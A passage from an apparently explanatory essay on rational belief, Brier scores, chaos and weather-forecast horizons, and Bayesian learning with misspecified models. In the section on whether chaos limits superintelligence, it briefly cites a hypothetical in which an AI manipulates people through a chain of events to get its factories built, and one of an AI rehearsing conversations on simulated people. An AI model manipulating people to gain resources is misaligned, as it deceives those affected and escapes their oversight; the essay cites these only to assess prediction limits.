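- It is irrational to have beliefs that expose you to a certain loss.

The third premise is a theorem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives both a claim and its denial a probability of 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for each ticket, $1.02 in all, and exactly one of the tickets will pay out $1, so they are certain to lose 2 cents. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: no set of such bets can guarantee a loss for a person whose beliefs obey the rules of probability.

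The usual objection is that people can refuse to bet. Someone with incoherent beliefs (beliefs that break the rules of probability) may also never meet a clever bookmaker, and may even profit from being incoherent. If they would buy both tickets for $1.02, they would also sell them for $1.02, for a guaranteed profit of 2 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". His remedy is to let people accept bets they consider fair or better than fair. People with coherent beliefs can then make guaranteed profits too, for example by buying both tickets for 98 cents, so incoherence no longer has an advantage.

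Even so, Christensen (1996) questions the step from guaranteed betting losses to rules for rational belief, since losing money is a practical problem and not obviously a fault in what one believes. The best reply, in the spirit of Ramsey and de Finetti, is that the loss only reveals an inconsistency. Someone who assigns a probability of 51% to both a claim and its denial values a certain dollar at $1.02, even if no one offers a bet.

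The physicist Richard Cox avoided betting altogether. *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961), which grew out of an article from 1946, starts from two axioms:

- The probability of a claim, on given evidence, determines the probability of its denial.
- The probability that two claims are both true depends only on the probability of the first and the probability of the second if the first is true.

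Cox illustrates the second with a medieval traveller, Sir John Maundeville, who wrote that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. To believe this, we have to think it likely that Maundeville was writing from memory rather than imagination, that if so his memory was sound, and that if both are true, what people had seen really was the Ark. In a similar example from Laplace, a story passes through twenty witnesses, each with a 9/10 chance of getting it right, and the probability that it is still correct at the end is 0.9²⁰, or less than 1/8.

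Cox also assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers and combine smoothly. He derived that any system of belief meeting all his conditions must be probability on some scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are two scales for the same temperatures.

The best-known objection is that the theorem needs more than these plausible assumptions. Halpern, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), constructs beliefs about a world with only twelve possible outcomes. They satisfy both axioms, and they combine smoothly, yet no change of scale turns them into probabilities. In ordinary probability, the order in which one combines three numbers makes no difference:

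(3/5 × 5/11) × 11/19 = 3/11 × 11/19 = 3/19
3/5 × (5/11 × 11/19) = 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19

In Halpern's example, the second order gives slightly less than 3/19. The axioms don't forbid this, because in such a small world no chain of events has these three probabilities in a row. With infinitely many events, there could be chains near enough to every combination to rule this out. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999), Halpern acknowledged that Cox had openly assumed that the order never matters. But Halpern considers this a strong assumption, and he finds it hard to see another assumption in the proof, about denials, as natural.

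Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, proves a similar theorem that covers finite cases and does not assume that degrees of belief are numbers. Two of its four requirements are that irrelevant information does not change a claim's plausibility, and that claim A is less plausible than claim B if A implies B but B does not imply A. The only system that satisfies all four defines a claim's plausibility as the share of possible cases in which the claim is true, which is also how Laplace defined probability. The theorem applies only if all background knowledge takes the form of definite statements, and Van Horn leaves open whether vaguer knowledge, such as a tendency for two things to occur together, can take that form.

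These objections make it doubtful that every rational agent must follow the rules of probability. They don't show that an agent goes wrong by following those rules, and the methods of Laplace and Bayes only require that it doesn't.

### Degrees of accuracy

Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. They asked 15 language models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers. One particularly incoherent set of answers gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor could exploit the gap for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

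The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The more coherent models also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though the scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Memorisation may partly explain the correlation, because some models' training data could have included the outcomes, and a model that had memorised them would be both coherent and accurate.

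Calibration isn't enough either. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. Anna says 50% every day. Ben says 80% on 50 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

Anna: 100 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.25
Ben: (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

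Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easy way to work them out. Base uncertainty is the score for forecasting the long-run average every time, here 0.25. To find the other two, replace each forecast with the frequency that actually followed it and score the result. Calibration error is the amount by which this improves on the original forecasts, and resolution is the amount by which it improves on the long-run average. A third forecaster, Carla, sorts the days exactly as Ben does but says 95% and 5%, which is overconfident:

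| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

Carla is badly calibrated but still scores better than Anna, and her fault is easier to fix. Anyone with a record of Carla's forecasts can read "95%" as 80% and do as well as Ben, but no adjustment to Anna's forecasts would show which days are more likely to be wet. Zhu and Ebert likewise say of weather forecasts in general that statistical correction can repair calibration but cannot add resolution. More information can add resolution, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term.

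Siegert tries out the method on forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature, which a US forecasting centre had produced each spring from 1983 to 2009 by running 24 simulations of the climate. The score is a version of the Brier score for quantities, measured in degrees, and lower is better:

| Forecast | Average score (°C) |
|---|---|
| Long-run record | 0.22 |
| Statistical forecast from the previous summer | 0.18 |
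| Simulations | 0.138 |
| Simulations, recalibrated | 0.136 |

Siegert first subtracted a constant 0.64 °C from the simulations, which had been running too warm. After that, recalibration hardly helped, so nearly all of the simulations' advantage over the long-run record came from resolution. The advantage is about half as large when they are compared with the previous summer instead, because temperatures were rising and the previous summer was a better guide than the long-run average. Siegert fitted and tested the corrections on the same 27 summers, so the figures are only an illustration. But the simulations outperformed both simple methods even though they were not exact models of the atmosphere.

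Base uncertainty is the score anyone can get just by knowing the average, and Ben's score is already well below it. It is easy to confuse with irreducible uncertainty, which is the best possible forecaster's score and may be lower than Ben's. Suppose that forecaster would say 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are rainy, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are rainy. The irreducible uncertainty is then 0.09.

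If the builder with the unfinished roof followed each forecaster for the 100 days, the covers and the rain damage would cost:

Anna: 100 covers, €4,000
Ben: 50 covers and 10 wet roofs, €2,000 + €1,000 = €3,000
Best possible: 50 covers and 5 wet roofs, €2,000 + €500 = €2,500

The best possible forecaster's model is inexact because it can't identify which 5 of the days with a 10% chance of rain will be wet, but no better model exists. All three forecasters face the same irreducible uncertainty, yet the builder's regret is €1,500 with Anna's forecasts and €500 with Ben's.

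## Chaotic systems and the prediction horizon

The best possible forecaster can usually tell whether it will rain tomorrow, but may do no better than the long-run average for a day three weeks away. How soon a forecast becomes useless depends on how fast its errors grow. In chaotic systems they grow exponentially, so defenders of premise 3, that imperfect models cap what any agent can achieve, often cite chaos.

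### How errors grow

Sensitive dependence on initial conditions means that two almost identical states of a system soon become very different. It needs no randomness. Even someone who knew the laws of motion exactly would turn a small mistake about where things are now into a large mistake about where they will be later. In a chaotic system, small errors grow on average by the same factor in each unit of time:

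error after time t = initial error × exp(kt)

The constant k is the rate of error growth, also called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, we can set the left side equal to the tolerance and solve for the time, T:

T = (1/k) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts out wrong by 0.1 °C, its error doubles every two days, and we can tolerate an error of 3.2 °C. Doubling every two days means that k is ln(2)/2, or 0.347 per day:

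Initial error 0.1 °C: T = ln(32)/0.347 ≈ 10 days
Initial error 0.05 °C: T = ln(64)/0.347 ≈ 12 days

Measuring twice as well adds only two days. To reach 20 days, the first measurement would have to be 32 times better.

T is the prediction horizon if the tolerance equals the typical size of the system's departures from its long-run average, because a forecast with larger errors is less accurate than simply predicting that average. The formula is strictly correct only for very small errors. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) explains that large errors grow more slowly and stop growing when they are as big as the difference between two randomly chosen weather situations.

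The rate k varies enormously between systems. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares systems by their Lyapunov time, 1/k, which is the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. The Lyapunov time is typically less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons. For the slow flow of the Earth's mantle, if it is chaotic at all, the time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos in the mantle doesn't limit any forecast that people care about.

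### Twelve bounces of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of length L = 5 cm between them.

Suppose the ball could be on either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the difference to 2d/R. After the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths are at least this far apart:

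L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d

So the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m = 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the centre or miss it completely. The horizon formula, with ln(5) as the growth rate per bounce and a tolerance of 2 cm, gives the number of predictable bounces for any starting precision:

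Position known to 1 millimetre: ln(20)/ln(5) ≈ 1.9 bounces
Position known to 1 micrometre: ln(20,000)/ln(5) ≈ 6.2 bounces
Position known to an atom's width: ln(200,000,000)/ln(5) ≈ 11.9 bounces

Measuring 1,000 times better adds only 4.3 bounces, wherever one starts.

The uncertainty principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an object as heavy as an 80-gram steel ball. That is ten million times finer than an atom's width, so the claim in AI Impacts' version of the argument that quantum mechanics rules out any precision finer than an atom isn't quite right. But the extra precision would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

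Heninger concludes that more thinking can't solve the problem, because the geometry is already simple and the difficulty lies in the measurement. A superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely made tables might still predict the ball's position after eight bounces better than humans can. At most twelve bounces are predictable, but someone who can judge the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict only two, so there is room to outperform humans even within this low limit.

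### The argument that chaos limits intelligence

Heninger and Johnson apply the same reasoning to intelligence in general. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics, and argue roughly as follows:

- Doing well at many tasks requires predicting what will happen.
- In a chaotic system, predictions fail once the initial error has grown large enough.
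- Some initial error is unavoidable, because instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb every system, and heat and quantum effects jostle things at small scales.
- Where success depends on a chaotic system, extra intelligence therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

A task can leave little room above human level either because people already do it almost perfectly or because no agent could ever do it well. AI Impacts uses games as examples. Almost any child can learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would have no advantage. Chess leaves a lot of room, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. In pinball, no agent can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back.

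Chaos is a good argument against some stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts mentions, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that leads to the AI's factories being built. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because some part of it would eventually depend on something chaotic. Brains may be another obstacle. Where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second, so an AI couldn't practice a conversation on a simulated person and rely on the real one to respond identically. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable anyway, perhaps because the relevant parts of their brains aren't chaotic or because the chaos averages out.

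Heninger and Johnson also concede that there is undoubtedly ample room to outperform humans at many tasks. They say a superintelligence could predict the statistics of chaotic motion better than we can, and might find patterns that we have missed. Even where the statistics drift unpredictably, some regularities can persist, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is distributed between large and small eddies.

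The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because long-term goals depend more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds their conclusion unlikely, because good rules of thumb are themselves difficult to discover, and the Swedish data might only mean that executives need other qualities, such as charisma, as well as intelligence. It thinks the argument is a reason to expect a smaller difference in skill between humans and a superintelligence, but not one close to zero.

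### Avoiding and steering chaos

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments like these would also rule out human intelligence. The reasoning is that achieving goals requires planning, planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so superintelligence is impossible. Nothing in this reasoning is specific to machines, yet people do make plans that work.

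Heninger and Johnson can reply that they claim only diminishing returns, which may apply to both humans and machines. But that doesn't support premise 4, that the limit lies near human level, unless people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The essay calls this very difficult to establish, because the claim has to be compatible with the large advances we still expect from human science. The claim must also rule out every way of going around chaotic systems or altering them.

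Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, mostly keeping it away from the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. He takes this as more evidence that chaos limits performance, since players have to stay where the world is predictable. Heninger had also inferred that nobody can do consistently well without predicting the ball. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the professionals' play refutes this. By his account, the best players can go for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue. Branwen's general point is that an agent only has to predict what matters to its choice. If one lever starts a game too chaotic to predict and another pays the maximum prize, the best agent pulls the second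 lever and never needs a model of the game.

Chaotic systems can also be steered. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within 1 mm and push it after every bounce. The uncertainty would grow to 5 mm by the next bounce, but a new measurement would bring it back to 1 mm. It would never exceed 5 mm, however long the game lasted. Fusion reactors depend on this kind of control. Without it, the hot plasma inside them would disperse within milliseconds, and the systems that hold it in place are fast but not especially sophisticated. Some methods need no measurements. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down quickly enough.

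An agent that can act repeatedly can stay in control beyond the prediction horizon, as long as it takes new measurements before its forecasts fail. Branwen calls speed, good prediction and powerful actions substitutes for one another. Sensitive dependence can even help the agent, because a tiny push in the right place has a large effect later. But choosing the right push for a particular result weeks ahead requires a forecast weeks ahead, so the prediction horizon limits this advantage too. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust what they do every day as new errors grew.

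A farmer deciding today whether to plant next week can't control the rain. Decisions like this depend on how far ahead a system can be predicted, and researchers have studied that horizon most for weather.

### Where the two-week limit comes from

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. This figure comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, based on early computer simulations of the whole atmosphere. Many people credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who discovered sensitive dependence in a simple model of convection in 1963. His model showed that a limit could exist, but not how long it was.

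Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024) retrace this history. Researchers ran several simulations from slightly different starting states and measured how fast the results diverged. The simulations disagreed, but in one of them, the Mintz–Arakawa model, the differences doubled every five days. In two weeks, errors that double at this rate grow about sevenfold:

2^(14/5) ≈ 7

If the initial error is about a seventh of the tolerance, the formula gives a horizon of two weeks. In *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, Shen and colleagues call the result a hypothesis and compare it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about progress in computer chips.

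If errors always doubled every five days, there would be no absolute limit on how far ahead we could forecast, because each halving of the initial error would extend the forecast by another five days. But the early simulations were too coarse to include small structures such as individual storm clouds, where errors grow much faster. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) points out that five days is therefore only an upper limit on the doubling time.

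In 1969, Lorenz described what would happen if errors grew faster the smaller they were. Suppose that halving today's error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 days

With these made-up figures, even nearly perfect measurements would add at most four days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. It is a much stronger limit than the one in pinball, where a better measurement always adds the same number of bounces. A 2019 Penn State study found this pattern. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports that mid-latitude forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days and that better technology could add another four or five.

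Lab Manager quotes the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel as saying that Lorenz "proved" a horizon exists even in principle. Vonich and Hakim (2026), however, note in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the 1969 model leaves out the processes that create large storms and dissipate energy, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged. A summary on a San Diego State University site also cautions against treating either of Lorenz's models as proof of a universal two-week limit.

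### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned from decades of past weather instead of using the equations of physics. GraphCast takes a description of the global atmosphere, predicts the atmosphere six hours later, and then repeats the step from its own prediction. They asked whether any starting description close to the official one would lead GraphCast to predict the weather that actually followed.

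Vonich and Hakim started the search with an ordinary forecast. They compared it with the real weather and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting description would affect the error. They adjusted the numbers to reduce the error, ran the forecast again and repeated this many times. They first tried to match only two days of weather, then gradually extended the period.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. Ten days into the forecasts, the error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the ordinary starting descriptions, and at least 77% lower in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such descriptions.

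For 61 of the starting times, they matched up to 32 days of weather. To measure how long these forecasts remained useful, they used the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and around 0 for a useless one, and forecasters usually count anything above 0.6 as useful. The new forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill after 33 days.

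Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather that followed to find the starting states, so these were not real forecasts. Similarly, someone who films the pinball through 12 bounces can work out afterwards where it started, almost to the width of an atom, but this wouldn't have helped them predict the bounces. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the right starting states in advance. Their closest attempt was to add the average of all their changes to each ordinary starting description, which lowered the error by only 1–2%.

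The changes may have corrected GraphCast's own errors as well as errors in the description of the atmosphere. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 new starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. Its improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two snapshots of the atmosphere that GraphCast starts from, which may explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that many of the changes were specific to GraphCast. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, the two models had improved by similar amounts.

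Vonich and Hakim still think the atmosphere's large-scale patterns must be predictable for about a month. They argue that if small disturbances ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting state would lead to the right weather after 30 days. Their conclusion would follow if the new starting states were better descriptions of the atmosphere. But a change to the starting state, chosen with hindsight, could also imitate the later effects of small disturbances that nobody could have measured at the start. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from a suitable starting state, but not whether any possible set of measurements could identify that state in time.

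### When less detail gives a better forecast

GraphCast may also misrepresent how small errors grow. In a physics-based simulation, tiny differences between starting states can grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In AI weather models, small errors grow no faster than larger ones, so the models don't reproduce the real butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both this fault and the models' accuracy to the coarse-grained data they learn from. The data leave out small structures and record the weather only at intervals, often of 6 to 24 hours.

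Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that serves as a miniature atmosphere, with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale disturbances. They trained AI models on different amounts of detail and compared their forecasts of the slow variables. In models trained on every variable at every time step, errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real equations, but the forecasts were about seven times worse than those of models trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Large-scale errors in the coarser models grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In the horizon formula, dividing k by eight makes T eight times as long.

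A similar pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by different amounts at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran these versions separately and measured how long the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6:

Steps of 24 hours: 9.3 days
Steps of 1 hour: 2.0 days

The 1-hour version also produced error growth more like the butterfly effect. This could be partly because it has to run 24 times to cover a single day, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up. But in the Lorenz 96 experiments, models that never saw the fast variables kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps, so short steps alone don't produce the rapid growth.

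Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of small disturbances on large weather patterns without simulating the disturbances, and so avoid most of the errors that come with simulating them. To benefit from including small disturbances, a detailed simulation would need accurate information about every one of them, which nobody has.

The long-run average is an extreme case of a model without detail, and past the horizon it beats even a perfect simulation. Suppose the temperature on a given date typically differs from its average by 5 °C. The average squared error is then:

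Forecasting the long-run average: 5² = 25
Simulation far past its horizon: 5² + 5² = 50

The simulation does twice as badly because its error includes its own random departure from the average as well as the real system's. AI Impacts suggests that the same may be true of people, and that good rules of thumb could predict someone's behaviour better than a simulation of all their neurons.

Leaving out detail has drawbacks. In their review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) note that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. A model that underestimates how fast errors grow could also be overconfident about its long-range forecasts.

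Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. They concluded that these models also struggle to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single starting date. At a scale of about 400 km, three of the models started with as much spread between their forecasts as the physics-based system, which left no room for growth. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with much less spread and failed to catch up.

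### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Vonich and Hakim compare their result with earlier estimates of the limit:

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a tenth of today's initial error, mid-latitudes | About 15 days |
| Detailed simulations from nearly identical starting states, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| The same, tropics | More than 20 days |
| Combining many forecasts | About 23 days |
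| GraphCast with hindsight | 27.5 days useful, 33 days detectable |

These figures measure different things. Simulations from nearly identical starting states measure how quickly two runs of the same model diverge. This gives the atmosphere's own limit only if the model represents small disturbances correctly. Combining forecasts averages out some of their random errors, so the combined forecast can stay skillful for longer than any single one. Vonich and Hakim define the limit as the time after which changing the starting state no longer improves the forecast.

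The main disagreement is about how strongly small disturbances affect large weather patterns. If the effect is strong, as in Lorenz's 1969 model, better measurements will soon stop improving forecasts, but if it is weak, as Vonich and Hakim suspect, they may still extend forecasts by weeks. Physics-based simulations support a strong effect, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that these simulations have known shortcomings and that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with them. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) defends the traditional view that no model can forecast individual weather systems once the initial uncertainty has grown to the size of normal variation. The best evidence for a longer limit would be accurate forecasts made in advance from better starting states, and nobody has produced such forecasts a month ahead.

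Forecasts of chaotic systems can improve before anyone settles how far ahead such systems can be predicted. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* reported that the company's model can give an extra day of warning of cyclones.

Slowly changing conditions, such as the temperature of the tropical Pacific, also allow some prediction beyond two weeks, because they can make a wet or warm week more likely even when nobody can tell which day it will rain. Probabilistic forecasts can therefore be useful without breaking the two-week limit, which many researchers still regard as insurmountable, according to the climatologist Judah Cohen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Paul, 2026, *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*). In autumn 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran a live contest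 for forecasts of the third and fourth weeks ahead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes the winner, MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct other models' forecasts. It came first for every weather variable in both weeks, ahead of 34 teams and the corrected physics-based forecasts of six government agencies.

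## Probabilistic models whose assumptions are false

Chaos would limit even a forecaster who knew the exact laws of the atmosphere. Real forecasters' models also get some of those laws wrong or leave things out. Someone who uses Bayes' rule to decide which of five such models to trust is therefore choosing among five false hypotheses, a problem called misspecification.

The standard guarantee for Bayesian learning applies only if the agent initially gives the true hypothesis some probability, however small. Its belief will then normally settle on the truth as observations accumulate. If the initial probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule only rescales existing probabilities.

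### Where belief goes when every hypothesis is false

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to belief in that case. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the theorem, belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, provided that the agent's actions don't affect the data. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse a hypothesis Q predicts than the true probabilities P:

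D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

For each outcome y, the logarithm compares its true probability with its probability under the hypothesis. The sum averages these logarithms over all outcomes, and is zero only if the hypothesis is exactly right.

Suppose a coin lands heads 45% of the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 60%, and thinks them equally likely at first:

30%: 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) ≈ 0.0498
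60%: 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.60) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.40) ≈ 0.0457

Both are 15 percentage points out, but 60% is slightly closer in relative entropy. Each head is twice as likely under the 60% hypothesis as under the other, and each tail is 4/7 as likely. After 2,000 typical flips, with 900 heads and 1,100 tails, the odds in favour of 60% are

2⁹⁰⁰ × (4/7)¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3,800 to 1

The agent now assigns 99.97% probability to a false hypothesis, and its forecasts have become worse. It initially gave both hypotheses equal weight, so it forecast a 45% chance of heads, which happened to be exactly right and had an expected Brier score of 0.2475. It now forecasts 60%, which has an expected score of 0.27. Someone who had never seen the coin and forecast 50% would have an expected score of 0.25.

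Luck also matters a great deal. With 880 heads instead of 900, the odds would be about 20 million to 1 in favour of 30%, and the agent favours 30% at the end of about 38% of runs of 2,000 flips. Berk's theorem describes the long run, but after 20,000 flips the agent still favours 30% in 17% of runs, and this falls to 0.15% only after 200,000 flips.

Several hypotheses can also tie for closest to the truth, and Berk showed that belief then need not settle on any of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it does so 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 2,000 flips, a lead of 30 for heads or tails is typical, which puts the odds at about a billion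 billion to one in favour of one hypothesis. If the other side later leads by 30, the agent becomes just as sure of the other hypothesis.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the theorem for finite lists of hypotheses, like the two for the coin. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to very large classes under further conditions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that when an agent with a wrong model makes choices that affect what it observes, its actions sometimes never settle. For example, a shopkeeper with a wrong model of demand might keep changing prices, concluding from sales at low prices that high prices would earn more, and from sales at high prices that low ones would.

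### When belief misses the best hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian learning can go wrong even when one hypothesis on the list is clearly the best. They studied regression, which here means predicting a number by modelling it as a weighted sum of other numbers (the inputs) plus random noise. Only four of the 50 possible inputs mattered. Under every hypothesis, the noise was equally large everywhere, but half the actual data points had no noise and the rest had more than average.

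One hypothesis on the list had the correct weights and would have predicted the average result perfectly. But the Bayesian learner assigned high probability to complicated hypotheses with many irrelevant inputs, predicted badly, and overestimated its own accuracy. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise level the same for every data point, the same learner did very well.

The learner needed far more data to recover with 100 possible inputs than with 50, although the extra inputs did no harm when the noise assumption was true. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the learner would never recover with unlimited inputs.

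The trouble comes from averaging over hypotheses. A weighted average of many complicated regressions can match noise that varies from place to place, which no single hypothesis on the list can do. Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned a high probability to what happened. The average assigns a higher probability to what happened than the best single hypothesis does, even though it predicts the result itself less accurately.

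Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee even when every hypothesis is false. If a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a Bayesian's total penalty is never much more than that of the best hypothesis on its list. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most ln 2, about 0.69, however many flips there are. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) derives the smallest excess that any such learner can guarantee when the data may come from a given class of sources outside its list. For the coin, the guarantee is only that the Bayesian will do about as well as someone who always says 60%.

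Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. Before applying Bayes' rule, their method raises the probability of the evidence to a power called the learning rate. A rate of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian learning, and at 0 the agent never changes its beliefs. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tests various rates by how well each would have predicted every data point from the earlier ones. For the coin, a rate of 0.1 would make the odds after 2,000 flips about 2.3 to 1 instead of 3,800 to 1, and the agent would forecast 51% instead of 60%.

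In the main experiment, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the noise assumption was false and slightly worse when it was true. The proof that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis needs restrictive conditions, which the experiment's regression problem doesn't meet. SafeBayes's developers also admit that they chose the data to cause trouble and that nobody yet knows how often real data do the same. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) instead gives the learning rate a probability distribution. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) prove in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that other ways of updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is misspecified, so this claim no longer rests on one experiment.

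### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on seven rules of consistency. Anyone who follows them acts as though maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, illustrates the theory with an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. The egg's two possible states and the cook's three possible acts give six consequences to compare.

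The theory requires the cook to list all of these before choosing. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to do this for a whole life, and thought it was too much even for a picnic or a game of chess. People have to limit their attention to a "small world" such as the omelette, and Savage could give no general rule for choosing one.

Even perfectly consistent choices in a small world can imply misleading probabilities. To adapt one of Savage's examples, suppose Jones may win a convertible and thinks a sunny summer is 50% likely. The car is worth $3,000 to him if the summer is sunny and $1,000 if it isn't, so he will value a ticket that wins the car in a sunny summer three times as highly as one that wins it in a dull summer. If his small world describes the prize only as "the car", these choices imply that he thinks a sunny summer is 75% likely. Savage showed that ruling out this kind of distortion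 requires comparing the small world with the full one, which nobody can describe.

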